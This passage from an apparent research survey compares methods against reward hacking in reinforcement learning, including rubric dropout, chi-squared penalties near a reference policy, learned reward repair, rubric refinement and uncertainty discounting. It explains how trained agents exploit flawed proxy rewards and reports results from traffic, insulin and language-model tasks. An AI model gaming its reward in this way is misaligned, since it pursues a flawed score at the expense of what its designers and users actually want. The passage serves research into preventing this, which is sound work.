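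In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. When half the criteria were ignored, a stronger judge's scores for the model's answers to science questions fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as overfitting to a point estimate, meaning a single best guess at the reward. Inverse reward design would replace that guess with a posterior over possible rewards, whereas dropout only varies which of the rubric's criteria are used, so the reward still can't penalise something the rubric leaves out.

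### Why the original inference does not scale

Inverse reward design requires solving a planning problem for every proxy reward the designer could have written. Mindermann and colleagues considered 10,000 of them. With a language model, each proxy would require a training run. Even at one hour each, 10,000 runs in sequence would take more than a year.

The inference also has to work when training is imperfect, because a run may not find the best behaviour for its reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note the related difficulty that, for complex nonlinear rewards, working out which policies could still be optimal given the evidence so far is intractable without further restrictions.

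A shortcut might work for small changes in behaviour. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour during training. If π₀(y | x) is the original probability of answer y and k is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives y a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ k).

In principle, a program could sample answers from the original model once and reweight them for each possible reward, without further training. But a sample of 1,000 answers would probably miss an exploit that the original model produces once in a million answers, and strong optimisation might make that exploit common.

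Inverse reward design also assumes that someone chose the proxy because of the behaviour it would produce. A reward network's weights are instead fitted by a program to people's judgements. Those judgements are the real evidence, and the answers people judged take the place of the training environment. A rubric is more like Alice's proxy, but its author may never have seen a model trained on it. For example, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write their initial rubrics from the questions alone.

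There appears to be no published work that applies inverse reward design directly to a large model.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Some methods still assume that a proxy is reliable only in the setting it was written for. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers imagine a typical range of behaviour and write a reward that works for it. For instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars drive as people usually do, but not when cars block the ramp, as in Pan and colleagues' simulation.

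They represent typical behaviour by a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. Their Theorem 5.1 limits the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

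Each gain is the new policy's improvement in a reward over the reference policy, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the states and actions the new policy visits differ from those the reference policy visits. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38.

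The method therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². This penalty is especially severe for behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. If a robot spends 20% of its time on lava and the reference policy spent 1%, χ² is 3.6. If the reference policy spent only 0.1%, χ² is about 40, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual penalty for language models, rises only from 0.43 to 0.88. If the reference policy never crossed lava, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, so the robot stays off it.

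Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. For the language model, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The table shows true reward, with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

| Setting | Proxy with no penalty | Reference policy | Proxy with the best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.2 |
| COVID restrictions | −29.6 | −12.3 | −10.7 |
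| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 9.2 |

In the COVID task, whose proxy omits political cost, the penalty prevented the disaster but improved on the reference policy by only about 16% as much as training on the true reward (−2.7) did. These results are for the best penalty strength, which a designer could not identify without knowing the true reward.

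Like inverse reward design, the method takes the training context into account, and it keeps much of that approach's caution. However, it does not infer which true rewards would explain the proxy.

Liu and colleagues return to using a set of possible true rewards. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent for the worst case among them. Their theorem also gives a tighter guarantee, raising the lower bound on the true gain in the example above from 0.38 to 0.46. But they don't assign probabilities to the rewards in the set, so an implausible reward counts as much as a plausible one.

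They also tried restricting the set to weighted sums of known features. This helped when the features were right, but the advantage shrank when the true reward used features that were missing in training. The unrestricted version's performance dropped only a little because it didn't rely on a fixed list of features.

### Repairing a written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written proxy as a partial guide. They train the correction g, described earlier, to minimise

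L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

- L_pref is the penalty for failing to predict the designer's preferences between paths.
- L⁺ averages g² on both paths in each pair that the original proxy ranks as she does.
- L⁻ averages g² on the path she prefers in each pair that the proxy ranks wrongly.

Suppose Alice's proxy scores a dirt route at 2 and a lava route at 8, but she prefers the dirt route. The model of preferences gives this choice a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁶), or 0.25%, so L_pref is 6.0. Lowering the lava route's score by 8 points raises the probability to 88% and reduces L_pref to 0.13. Raising the dirt route's score by 8 points would reduce L_pref just as much, but it would add 64 to L⁻.

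They tested the method on the traffic, COVID, insulin and tomato tasks against alternatives that included learning a reward from scratch and using Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The insulin proxy put cost ahead of health, the reverse of the flaw that Pan and colleagues studied. After two rounds of repair, the method earned more true reward than every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched the best alternative in traffic. By the end, it still matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks.

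The repaired policies also did better than the reference policies. Removing L⁺ and L⁻ made the results worse and less stable. All the preferences came from simulated designers based on the true reward, so the experiments did not test how well people could make the comparisons. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse.

This approach needs one training run per round instead of one for every possible proxy. It treats the proxy as useful information but does not use the training environment. It also drops the posterior and the cautious planning, since each round produces a single corrected reward for the agent to maximise.

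### Refining a rubric where errors matter most

Zhang and colleagues show that a language model's performance depends mainly on how well the proxy ranks the best answers. They assume that the original model's answers have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy's scores have the same range but may put the answers in the wrong order. With the training penalty described above, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its proxy score.

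If the penalty strength k is 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest proxy scores ends up with 63% of the probability, and the lowest tenth with less than 0.01%. If the proxy swaps the best tenth of answers with the second-best tenth, the average true score after training falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Swapping the two worst tenths lowers it by only about 0.00001.

They therefore refine a rubric by comparing excellent answers. A language model compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, then adds or sharpens criteria to tell them apart. The process repeats with the new top two.

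| Rubric used for training on health questions | Wins against a stronger model | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which may have favoured this method. The improvement on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, is stronger evidence.

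This method can add a missing feature, unlike most methods based on a fixed feature set. But it doesn't infer what the rubric's author wanted, and it optimises the refined rubric without further caution. It may also miss a flaw that all the excellent answers share, because such a flaw creates no difference between them.

*MetaRubric* (2026) comes closer to treating the rubric as evidence of intent. It revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to preserve what the initial rubric was meant to require. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, so it can be combined with methods applied later.

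### Lowering uncertain rewards

Other methods keep only the caution of inverse reward design. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it when a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's score, as some cautious planners do when scoring paths.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes an agent give less weight to a reward as either of two signs of uncertainty increases. The first is disagreement within an ensemble of networks that estimate how much reward an action will lead to. The second is disagreement among the people who score the action. In grid and simulated robot tasks, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, although the experiments used three simulated annotators in place of people.

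Neither method accounts for why someone wrote the reward or what setting they had in mind. Singha's method also assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption fails when the annotators all make the same mistake. If they all overlook lava and every network is trained on their scores, both kinds of disagreement can be low where the reward is most wrong.
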